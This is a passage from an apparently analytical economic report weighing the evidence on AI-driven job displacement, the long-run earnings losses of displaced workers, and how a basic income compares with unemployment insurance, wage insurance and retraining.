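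The result hardest to reconcile with the payroll study comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism and software development, and linked the answers to official records of their pay and hours. The second survey, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived, and made the same comparison between workplaces. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent.

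Chatbots did change the work itself. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking AI output. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark just as it did in the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their young staff any more than other workplaces did, which is evidence against the simple explanation that firms buy AI and stop hiring juniors.

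This evidence leaves some versions of the job-displacement argument untested. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't misses any effect common to both. If managers everywhere are hiring less because they expect AI to do the work soon, the comparison won't show it. Firms that adopt AI may also have already been growing faster, which could explain why, in a study that SIEPR cites, American firms that bought AI tools increased employment by 10 per cent over the next two years. The Danish records also end in December 2024, when most people were using AI to answer questions and draft text, before agents could complete whole projects.

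Some of the evidence on layoffs is less reassuring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a 2026 study of California unemployment insurance claims that found tentative signs of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

News reports about AI and jobs often rely on the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts the job cuts that American employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, or 28 per cent of the total. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160 per cent more than a year earlier.

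These figures count announced job cuts, not departures. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, notes that Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Consumer products companies announced more cuts that month than any other industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more than any other state. That single company's plan probably accounts for much of the November total. AI-related cuts were more than 16 times as high in November as in October, but AI's ability to replace people can't have grown that much in a month.

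Employers also choose which reasons to give. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating than that it hired too many people in the pandemic or needs cash to pay for data centres, and SIEPR reports that economists and industry leaders are sceptical of layoffs attributed to AI. An employer worried about its reputation could instead leave AI out. The count includes only job cuts, not new jobs or, more importantly, the people employers decide not to hire, who make up most of the effect in the payroll data.

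The overall total of announced job cuts is also poor evidence that AI is harmless. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41 per cent fewer than in the same period of 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, which had announced unusually large cuts the year before.

### Whether small effects will stay small

All these studies describe the effects of AI systems that are now out of date. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025 in a paper of the same name, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, about twice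 the score of the strongest earlier models in its comparison. The ADP data end five months before that report, and the Danish data end ten months before the index was introduced.

A score of 41.3 per cent doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3 per cent of freelancers, because the client still has to find out which projects went wrong. Most employees also do work that nobody could write down as a self-contained brief. Still, an employer deciding whether to hire a junior designer in 2027 will face a very different choice from one who decided in 2024.

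Employers are also slow to use what AI can already do. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that language models could speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but people used Claude for only 33 per cent of them. SIEPR reports that about 20 per cent of firms in the Census Bureau's business survey use AI. Only 5 per cent report any effect on employment, split equally between gains and losses. Companies bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the economic returns didn't show up until the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised work around the machines.

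This delay makes the figures so far less reassuring, because effects would likely be small at this stage even if they later became large. It also gives workers and governments time to adjust. A firm that reorganises over ten years rather than two can cut jobs as staff retire or leave, instead of dismissing them.

The effects also need not grow in proportion to what AI can do. Massenkoff and McCrory mention a model of jobs in which employment may fall only once AI has reached every task. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages rose for decades before they collapsed. In either case, a linear extrapolation from the first four years would be misleading.

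People have often been wrong to predict large job losses from what was technically possible. Massenkoff and McCrory recall a well-known estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. Employers could have moved the work abroad but mostly didn't. A high score on an AI benchmark is likewise evidence of what employers could do.

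Forecasts differ widely. In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. With unemployment at 4 per cent, the early end of his timeline now looks wrong, but most of the period is still to come. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, gives median forecasts of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that it happens this century.

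Those dates are a poor guide to when displacement might begin. The milestone requires AI to beat very good professionals in every such occupation, but an employer can replace an average worker in one occupation long before that if the machine is cheap enough. Displacement could also come later than the milestone if firms were slow to adopt AI or customers wanted to deal with people. The forecasts also predate the latest Remote Labor Index result by half a year. Still, they suggest that most of the panel don't expect human office work to become obsolete within a few years, as the case for replacing wages soon would require.

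### Early signs of mass displacement

The national unemployment rate would be one of the last indicators to show job losses from AI. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method would detect a rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point among the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to the unexposed. A quarter of the American labour force is over 40 million people, so around 400,000 could lose their jobs before the method detected it. The recession of 2007 to 2009 doubled unemployment. A white-collar slump of that severity would raise the rate in the most exposed group from 3 to 6 per cent, which the method would clearly detect.

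Payroll data could give an earlier warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month on a public dashboard, described in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026). If separations began to rise in exposed occupations while staying flat elsewhere, that would mean employers had moved from not hiring beginners to dismissing people. Another warning sign would be the shortfall spreading to workers in their thirties and forties, whose experience seems to have protected them. A recession could also cause both changes without AI, so the comparison with less exposed occupations matters more than the totals.

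Judging the harm would also require knowing where people go. If young people who can't get into software find equally good work as electricians, exposed occupations can shrink without much harm. If they leave the labour force, unemployment may stay low while the share of people in work falls. ADP's sample can't show which happens, because young people not hired by firms in the sample may have found work at other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would ideally have frequent records of every worker's employment, age and occupation to check whether their findings hold for the whole economy.

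## What happens to workers who lose their jobs

Economists have used records that follow individual workers for many years to find out whether people who lose a job recover their income through a new one. Step 3 of the argument is that they do not. Few of the job losses in these records had anything to do with AI, but how much income a worker loses depends largely on what work they find next. Past closures and layoffs are therefore a reasonable guide to job losses from AI, as long as there are other jobs to find.

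### How economists measure the loss

An earnings loss is the gap between what a displaced worker earns and what the same worker would have earned without the job loss. Researchers can't observe the second amount, so they estimate it from the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs.

Suppose a machinist earned $50,000 before the factory closed and earns $42,000 five years later. Machinists at factories that stayed open also earned $50,000 at the start and now earn $55,000. The loss is therefore $13,000 a year, or 26 per cent of the old salary. Comparing only the machinist's own pay before and after would give a loss of $8,000.

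This only works if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. An employer who dismisses two people out of a hundred may pick the least productive, whose pay might have stagnated anyway. Researchers therefore concentrate on closures and mass layoffs, in which many people lose their jobs whatever their performance, and follow both groups from several years before the event. In simplified form, the usual model is:

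earnings = the worker's usual level + the general change that year + the effect of age + the effect of a job loss k years ago

The first term controls for permanent differences between people, and the second controls for booms and slumps. Estimating the last term separately for each value of k shows how the loss changes over time.

### Losses that last for decades

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) applied this method to the quarterly earnings of 5 per cent of Pennsylvania's workforce from 1974 to 1986. The sample included 9,568 people who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 who stayed, all of whom had worked for the same firm for at least six years. Those who left firms that had shrunk by more than 30 per cent still earned about 25 per cent less than expected six years after leaving, with little sign of recovery after the third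 year.

The displaced workers' pay had begun to fall about three years before they left, as temporary layoffs became more common. A researcher with only one year of earnings from before they left would have found a loss little more than half as large. Jacobson and colleagues also found that manufacturing workers who moved to another sector lost 38 per cent of their earnings. Those who found a job in exactly the same industry still lost 20 per cent, so the decline of their industry can't explain the whole loss.

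Western Pennsylvania was in a deep slump at the time. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the average loss would have been about 30 per cent smaller if the whole state's labour market had been as strong as Philadelphia's. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) reports smaller losses in Connecticut, of more than 30 per cent at first and up to 15 per cent after six years. In both states the losses fell mainly on people who claimed unemployment insurance, and Pennsylvania had an unusually large share of these claimants.

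For the country as a whole, the standard figures come from Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, who used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They followed men aged 50 or younger who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and left when the firm cut at least 30 per cent of its workforce. To express 20 years of losses as one number, they discounted future losses by 5 per cent a year, so that $1,000 lost in the eleventh year counts as $614. On average, the men lost 1.7 years of their earlier earnings. The loss was much larger for those who lost their jobs when unemployment was high:

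| National unemployment rate in the year of the job loss | Loss, in years of earlier earnings | Loss, as a share of what they would have earned over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | 1.06 | 9.9 per cent |
| 5.0 to 5.9 per cent | 1.56 | 10.9 per cent |
| 6.0 to 6.9 per cent | 1.58 | 10.7 per cent |
| 7.0 to 7.9 per cent | 2.07 | 14.4 per cent |
| 8 per cent or more | 2.82 | 19.8 per cent |

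A man earning $50,000 a year would lose $53,000 under the conditions in the first row and $141,000 under those in the last. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, so the first row is closest to present conditions. But a large wave of job losses from AI would raise unemployment, so people who lost their jobs later would have a harder time than those who lost them earlier.

The basic income of $1,000 a month that Andrew Yang proposed, if it kept pace with prices, would be worth about $157,000 over 20 years by the same method, which is more than the average loss in any row on a $50,000 salary. But a flat $12,000 a year would be less than the average loss at first and more than the average loss later. In the first year, men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 per cent less than expected, or $19,500 on that salary, and those who lost them in an expansion earned 25 per cent less,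 or $12,500. Between 10 and 20 years later, the annual loss was 15 to 20 per cent after a recession and about 10 per cent after an expansion.

The estimates depend somewhat on the comparison group. Davis and von Wachter compared the men with others who stayed with their employers for at least the next few years. Including people who quit or left in smaller layoffs in the comparison group would reduce the estimated loss by about a quarter. They think the larger figure is closer to the truth, and they get similar results when they compare everyone at a shrinking firm with everyone at other firms, so that the employer's choice of whom to dismiss doesn't affect the result. Still, a comparison with workers who kept their jobs may overstate the loss for someone in an occupation that AI is eroding, because that person might not have kept the job for long anyway.

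Not every layoff causes these losses. American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter around 2011. Davis and von Wachter think that many of these layoffs, perhaps most, cause little hardship, and they deliberately studied the kind that often causes hardship.

### Lower pay in the next job

A worker can lose earnings by working fewer hours or by earning less per hour. Most American states record only total earnings, but employers in Washington State also report hours. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, used these records to compare 2,690 people who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010 with 13,290 who kept theirs. Five years later, the displaced workers earned 16 per cent less than the comparison group. In the first year nearly all the loss came from fewer hours, but by the fifth year about 70 per cent came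 from lower hourly pay.

More than half of the fall in displaced workers' hourly pay, 57 per cent, came from losing a good match with an employer, as when a technician's particular mix of skills suits one factory unusually well. Only about 17 per cent came from moving to employers that generally pay less. Some 70 per cent of the workers moved to employers whose general level of pay was at least as high as at the old firm, and they still took substantial pay cuts. The remaining 26 per cent of the fall includes lost seniority and any stigma from having lost a job.

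Lachowska and colleagues included only people with some earnings in every calendar year. This leaves out those who stopped working altogether, and so understates the importance of lost hours. They also included only people who claimed unemployment insurance at some point, so if Washington resembles Connecticut and Pennsylvania, the average loss among all displaced workers was probably smaller than 16 per cent.

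For workers like these, step 3 is half right. Most found new jobs, but those jobs didn't restore their old incomes. Unemployment benefits end when someone starts work, although the loss of hourly pay can continue for years. Wage insurance is designed for this loss of pay, and temporarily covers part of the gap between the old wage and a lower new one. A basic income would also continue after the worker found a job, but the amount wouldn't depend on how much pay the worker had lost.

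### Americans who lost their jobs since 2023

The most recent figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), based on a household survey the bureau conducts every two years. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. Another 4.1 million lost jobs they had held for a shorter time.

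By January 2026, 66.1 per cent of the long-serving workers had new jobs, 18.3 per cent were unemployed and 15.7 per cent had left the labour force. People aged 25 to 54 were much more likely to have new jobs (72.9 per cent) than those aged 55 to 64 (57.3 per cent). Occupation made little difference. The share with new jobs was 65.3 per cent both for managers and professionals and for production and transport workers.

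About 49 per cent of workers who had lost full-time jobs and were back in full-time work earned at least as much as before, compared with about 62 per cent two years earlier. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table of displaced full-time workers, roughly 1.34 million people reported their earnings. Of these, 28 per cent earned at least a fifth less than in their old job, and 23 per cent earned at least a fifth more.

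The drop from 62 to 49 per cent is worrying because it means people are finding work about as often as before but on worse terms. But the earlier figure reflected the hiring boom after the pandemic and rapid inflation, which pushed up pay in dollars. In January 2012, during the slow recovery from the financial crisis, the share was 46 per cent. The survey also can't show how much of the change is due to AI. The most common reason for losing a job, at 44.4 per cent, was that the employer had abolished the position or shift. That category includes jobs lost when a bank replaces clerks with software as well as jobs lost when it merges two departments.

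The 49 per cent figure excludes displaced workers who have no job, work part-time or have become self-employed, so it does not mean that half of displaced workers lose nothing. Only about 656,000 of the 3.3 million, or one in five, are known to be back in full-time work at their old pay or better.

Even workers who report earning as much as before may have lost income because of the layoff. Someone who earned $60,000 in 2023, lost the job and now earns $60,000 elsewhere counts in the survey as earning the same. But if former colleagues who stayed now earn $66,000, a long-run study would record a loss of $6,000 a year. It would also compare today's pay with pay from several years before the layoff, when the firm was still healthy, while the survey relies on what people remember of the job they lost.

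The survey covers small firms, ordinary layoffs and people close to retirement, which the long-run studies mostly leave out. This makes it the better source for how many people need help now. But it looks back only three years, so it can't show how long they will need help.

### What the averages hide

An average loss of one year's earnings could mean that everybody loses a year's pay, or that one person in five loses five years' pay and the others lose nothing. To find out which is closer to the truth, *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate loss for each of 15,500 workers whose firms in West Germany closed between 2000 and 2005. It compares each worker with 20 people in similar jobs at firms that stayed open, weighting their earnings so that the average tracks the worker's own pay before the closure. The estimated loss is the gap between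 that average and the worker's pay after the closure.

Over five years, the workers lost 1.26 years of earnings on average, but the most common loss was only 0.28 years, a little over three months' pay. A small group with catastrophic losses pulled up the average. Nearly a quarter of the workers, 3,631 people, earned more than they would have if their firm had survived. This range of outcomes also occurred among 30 workers from a single heating and air-conditioning firm, 29 of whom had completed an apprenticeship. About a third of them had immediate and steep losses, while many others soon caught up or did better than expected.

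When Hanushek and colleagues divide the workers into ten equal groups by size of loss, the average earnings of the six worst-hit groups don't return to the expected path within five years. Their statement that most workers recover quickly is more optimistic than these results. The most common loss is small because small losses are similar in size, while large ones vary widely. This doesn't mean that more than half of the workers lose almost nothing.

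American losses may also be less concentrated. Davis and von Wachter report that in the Social Security data the median worker's loss is about as large as the average and lasts longer. If a few very large losses accounted for most of the American average, the median would be much smaller.

Average losses differed between groups, but workers' characteristics were poor predictors of how much each person lost. German women lost 1.6 years of earnings on average and men 1.1. People without vocational training or a degree lost 1.9 years and university graduates 0.8. Age, sex, education and citizenship, together with the worker's firm, occupation and town, explained only 17 per cent of the variation in losses. The same characteristics explained about 70 per cent of the variation in what the workers would have earned without the closure, so noisy estimates are unlikely to be the main reason they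 predicted losses poorly.

Hanushek and colleagues also formed 855 pairs of workers matched by firm, occupation, sex and age group, with one worker from the quarter with the smallest losses and one from the quarter with the largest. The worker with small losses usually moved straight into a stable job, often in another industry or region, while the worker with large losses was slow to find work and then kept changing jobs. This doesn't prove that moving quickly protects people, since having a good offer makes it easier to move quickly. Family circumstances, luck or small differences in ability may explain why one worker lost more than the other.

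Some of the severe earnings losses in the German data may not be real, because the records don't cover civil servants or the self-employed. Someone who left a closing factory to open a successful repair shop counts as earning nothing.

Campaigners who quote the average loss make a typical job loss sound worse than it is, while opponents who cite the most common loss, three months' pay, leave out the people who lose several years' pay.

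The weak predictions are also a problem for any programme that picks recipients in advance by age, education or occupation, as Hanushek and colleagues point out. Paying everyone would avoid this problem, but so would compensating people after their earnings fall, which would cost much less. An equal payment to every displaced worker would give money to the quarter who came out ahead and might still leave the worst-hit with a fraction of their old income.

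### Whether technology makes the losses worse

A cook whose restaurant closes can still cook for somebody else, but when software takes over a job, other employers may no longer want the skill either. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change.

*Technological change and the consequences of job loss* uses online job advertisements to measure how much demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, and compares this growth with the pay changes that displaced workers reported in a government survey. Workers from the occupations where demand grew fastest lost the most pay, mainly because they had to leave the occupation. For example, a bookkeeper who can't use the software that new vacancies require might take a worse-paid clerical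 job where the old skills are enough.

The 45 per cent is a share of the pay cut, so it doesn't measure how many jobs technology destroys. The bookkeeper's employer may have gone bankrupt for reasons unrelated to software. AI may also affect displaced workers differently from earlier software. If it took over the expert parts of their work, they could stay in their occupations more easily.

Economists at Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion in an April 2026 research note, described by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. They used surveys that have followed more than 20,000 Americans through their careers. Over the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of people displaced from occupations that technology was shrinking grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those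 of other displaced workers. People from the shrinking occupations also took about a month longer to find work and tended to end up in more routine jobs.

The bank's economists used occupation to identify workers displaced by technology, so a typist whose employer went bankrupt would count as one. The result therefore compares shrinking occupations with stable ones, which is still useful because AI would presumably shrink occupations too.

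Lichtenberg reports that young, urban and college-educated workers had losses about half as large as those of other workers displaced by technology. But comparisons by age depend on how losses are measured. In Davis and von Wachter's data, men in their twenties lost the equivalent of 2.1 years of their pay before they lost their jobs, and men in their thirties lost 1.2 years, because the younger men had low pay that would have risen quickly. As a share of what they would have earned, men in their twenties lost about 10 per cent over 20 years, while men in their fifties lost 24 per cent over the ten years the calculation covers for them.

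None of these figures cover young people who can't get a first job in an exposed occupation. The closest evidence comes from people who finish their education in a recession. *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (von Wachter, 2020) reviews this research and finds large initial earnings losses that fade after ten to fifteen years. The weak hiring of beginners since 2022 could cause similar losses, though perhaps smaller ones, because it is concentrated in certain occupations, while a recession reduces hiring almost everywhere.

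Technology can also hold back people who keep their jobs. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, used more than 18 million American résumés to work out how people typically move between occupations. They combined these moves with local wages to estimate the lifetime earnings a worker in each occupation and place could expect. They used the pace of robot adoption in European industries, which American labour markets are unlikely to influence, to separate the effect of robots from other local changes.

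One additional industrial robot per 1,000 workers reduced expected lifetime earnings in an area by about 1.5 per cent, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for two-thirds of the loss, and fewer moves into better-paid occupations accounted for the rest. Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, and a college education gave little protection. Jacobson and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Pennsylvania, where people who kept their jobs at shrinking firms also fell behind workers elsewhere.

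A programme that pays only displaced workers would miss these people, which is a reason to make support broader than unemployment insurance. This doesn't establish that support should be universal, because a wage subsidy or a tax credit for low earners could also reach people who still have jobs. Petrova and colleagues recommend apprenticeships, retraining and investment in the places most affected.

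### Which exposed workers could adapt

The occupations most exposed to AI include many well-paid ones, whose members often have savings and live in cities with many employers. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combine such advantages into an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which cover about 96 per cent of American workers. The index gives equal weight to four things:

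- typical savings after subtracting unsecured debt
- how closely the occupation's skills match those needed in other occupations, especially growing ones
- how densely employment is concentrated where its members work
- the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, while 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. According to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), 86 per cent of those 6.1 million are women, because most of the group do clerical and administrative work.

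Similar exposure can go with very different scores. An adaptive capacity of 14 means that an occupation scores higher than those of 14 per cent of workers:

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59 per cent | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50 per cent | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Interpreters and translators | 82 per cent | 29 | 53,000 |
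| Information security analysts | 54 per cent | 97 | 179,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 per cent | 100 | 385,000 |

If AI displaced only some of these workers, the index would be a reason to help secretaries and clerks first, and 6.1 million people are few enough for a targeted programme. But the index ranks occupations against each other, so a high score means only that people are better placed than most other workers. Marketing managers would still be at the top if jobs became harder to find everywhere, even though they too would find it harder to get work.

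A high score also doesn't guarantee a small loss of earnings. Savings can cover the rent during a long job search, but most of the studies Manning and Aguirre review find that extra money has little effect on pay in the next job. They also cite conflicting evidence on education. In one American study, graduates' wages fell by 20 per cent after a job loss and those of high-school dropouts by 3 per cent, while a Swedish study found smaller losses among better-educated workers.

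The German results also call for caution, because occupation and other known characteristics explained little of what happened to each person. A secretary with savings in Chicago may cope better with losing a job than a marketing manager with debts in a small town. The index is more useful for deciding where to open an advice centre than for deciding who should receive money.

### Health and families

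Losing a job can also shorten people's lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the earnings records of Pennsylvanian men with national death records from 1980 to 2006. According to Davis and von Wachter's summary, death rates among men who lost stable jobs in the early 1980s rose by up to 100 per cent soon afterwards. The increase then shrank but lasted for the next 20 years. If it continued for life, it would reduce these men's life expectancy by 1 to 1.5 years.

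Pennsylvania in those years was a very bad case, so most job losses probably do less harm. But researchers have also found higher death rates after job loss in Sweden and Norway, which have public health insurance and generous benefits. This suggests that income support doesn't remove the whole risk, perhaps because people also lose purpose and social contact. Davis and von Wachter also cite evidence that children do worse at school after a parent loses a job, and that a lasting fall in a father's earnings reduces his sons' later earnings.

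### Evidence from economies with other jobs

All these people lost their jobs in economies where many other jobs were available. More than 60 per cent of the German workers with the smallest losses changed industry straight after the closure, and about 40 per cent changed occupation. They could do so because other industries were hiring. If AI took over clerical work everywhere, a secretary who would once have become a receptionist or payroll clerk might find those jobs gone too.

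Manning and colleagues' index draws mostly on local closures and layoffs, and they warn that if AI hits several related occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than a worker's savings or skills. Optimistic forecasts also depend on jobs being available. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, argues that job losses won't be permanent if technology continues to create new work as it always has.

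Recessions give some idea of what would happen if jobs became scarce. In Davis and von Wachter's data, each additional percentage point of unemployment adds about 0.23 years of earnings to a displaced worker's loss. But average unemployment never exceeded 10 per cent in any year of that data, and Dario Amodei forecasts 10 to 20 per cent. Extrapolating to 15 per cent would give a loss of nearly four years' earnings. The true figure could be much larger, because employers began hiring again when past recessions ended, which might not happen after automation.

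## Unconditional payments compared with insurance and retraining

Most displaced workers find another job, usually at lower pay. Unemployment insurance replaces part of the income they lose between jobs, wage insurance makes up part of the pay cut in their next job, and retraining can make that cut smaller. All three are for people who have lost work. Step 5 of the argument is that the government should pay everyone, so supporters of a basic income have to show what it would do better than these programs.

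### Unemployment insurance

American workers who lose a job through no fault of their own generally receive about half of their old pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The states set the details. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay for at most 12 weeks and Massachusetts for up to 30, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from the Washington research centre Equitable Growth. Payroll taxes on employers fund most of the benefits. Recipients must have earned enough over roughly the previous year and must look for work.

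The benefit pays the rent while people search for a suitable job, but it also makes finding one less urgent. Economists weigh these effects with a rule that Martin Baily derived in the 1970s and Raj Chetty generalised in 2006. Suppose the government raises benefits so that people already out of work receive another $100. If some of them then take longer to find a job, and the longer spells cost $50, taxpayers pay $150 in all. The increase is worthwhile only if $100 does the unemployed at least as much good as $150 would do the taxpayers. In its simplest form, the rule is that benefits are at the right level when:

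(value of a dollar to the unemployed − value of a dollar to the employed) / value of a dollar to the employed = ε

Here ε, which is 0.5 in the example, is the percentage by which time out of work grows when benefits rise by 1 per cent. Researchers cannot observe the value of a dollar directly, so they approximate the left-hand side by multiplying the fall in people's spending after a job loss by their aversion to risk. If risk aversion is 2 and people cut their spending by 25 per cent, the result is 0.5 and benefits are about right. If they cut it by 10 per cent, the result is 0.2 and benefits are too high.

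By this rule, money does the most good when it reaches people whose spending has just dropped. A payment to somebody whose income hasn't changed provides no insurance. But a UBI has the advantage that people keep it when they take a job, whereas a worker who used to earn $60,000 a year and now gets half of that in benefits loses $2,500 a month by taking one. The taxes that fund a UBI also reduce the reward for working, though, and they affect many more people.

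### Wage insurance

The United States has run wage insurance only as a small part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Congress created TAA in 1962 and let it lapse in 2022. Workers or their representatives petitioned the Department of Labor, and if an investigator found that trade had caused the job losses, everyone who lost a job at that plant in the relevant period qualified. They could take a free training course and draw unemployment benefits for up to three years while they trained.

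Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead. It paid half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. The new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the age limit to measure the effect. People who lose their jobs at 49 and at 50 have nearly the same prospects, so a jump in employment at exactly 50 probably comes from wage insurance. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which lowers employment. The paper therefore measured the change at 50 among workers whose petitions the Department of Labor had rejected, and subtracted it. The records covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

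Workers who qualified for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. Workers just under the minimum age earned $68,630, so the gain was about a quarter.

The gain came from people going back to work about three months sooner. Their new jobs paid no less and lasted as long, although a subsidy for low-paid jobs might be expected to push people into worse ones. Hyman, Kovak and Leive suggest that employers offer less to people who have been out of work for longer, and that returning early therefore made up for being less choosy.

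The programme also paid for itself. The government spent about $3,100 per eligible worker, by the most likely estimate, and got back about $10,800 through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. The extra taxes made up a little under half of that, enough to cover the cost on their own.

A national programme might do less well. Less than 0.3 per cent of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible, too few for employers to change the wages they offered. If most job seekers had wage insurance, some firms could offer less and leave the government to make up part of the difference. Workers who found jobs faster might also take them from other applicants. The study covers people of about 50, so it can't show whether a 30-year-old would respond the same way. Earlier programmes in Canada and Germany had small or unclear effects, partly because their rules kept most workers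 out. The Canadian one required a new full-time job within 26 weeks, but over 40 per cent of the eligible Americans who found work took longer.

These results are not evidence that a UBI would raise employment. People returned to work quickly because wage insurance paid them only once they had a job.

### Retraining

TAA also produced some of the best evidence on retraining. The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators were more lenient than others, so whether similar workers got help depended on who handled their case. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) compares these workers. Over the next ten years, those whose petitions succeeded earned close to $50,000 more in total, both because they had better pay and because more of them worked. The yearly gain had faded by the end of that period, perhaps because technology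 kept changing which skills employers wanted. The comparison measures the effect of TAA as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effect of the courses from that of the longer benefits.

Earlier evaluations were less favourable. *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Muhlhausen, 2013), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited a 2012 evaluation as evidence that the programme did not improve earnings. When studies compare participants with other unemployed people, it is hard to rule out that those with the worst prospects are the most willing to spend years retraining, which would make a useful programme look ineffective. Hyman's comparison avoids this problem. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of workers in Virginia, found that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects, so older workers may not need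 to go back to college to do as well.

Results from other American training programmes are mixed. The main exception is sector-focused training, which prepares people for occupations where local employers are hiring. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites a review by Lawrence Katz and colleagues of programmes that screen applicants, teach technical and social skills, and help with problems such as childcare or transport. Participants had large and lasting gains in earnings, mainly because they moved into better-paid jobs. But because of the screening, the results apply to applicants whom the programmes judged likely to succeed. The number of displaced workers who can move into these occupations is also limited by how many workers local employers need.

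Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, matched people in about 108,000 spells of federally funded training from 2012 to 2023 to similar people who had received only help with job search. Trainees from the half of occupations more exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, against average earnings of around $40,000 a year before training. Those who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general skills.

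A newer version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* adds data for 2024 and finds that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of it came from moving into less exposed work. The later figure amounts to $12,000 a year, the same as the basic income Andrew Yang proposed.

These estimates are probably too optimistic for the average trainee. The 2025 version includes only people who had earnings in all three quarters after the programme, so it leaves out anyone who trained and found no work. The returns were also highest when employers were short of staff. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common exposed occupations in the sample were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. The results therefore provide little evidence about programmers or lawyers.

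Jacobs and Canedy are more sceptical. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) analysed over 23 million records from the same federal programme and found that it rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many went back to their old field. Pay often rose afterwards, but people tend to seek help when their earnings are unusually low, and some people's earnings would have recovered anyway.

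The disagreement is partly about who counts as a participant. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues report only about 1.7 million spells of occupational training in twelve years, so most of the 23 million records must belong to people who received other services, such as help with job search. The two findings are compatible if training works for the few who get it. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth of what the average advanced economy spends on training and employment services.

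### A worker who loses $45,000

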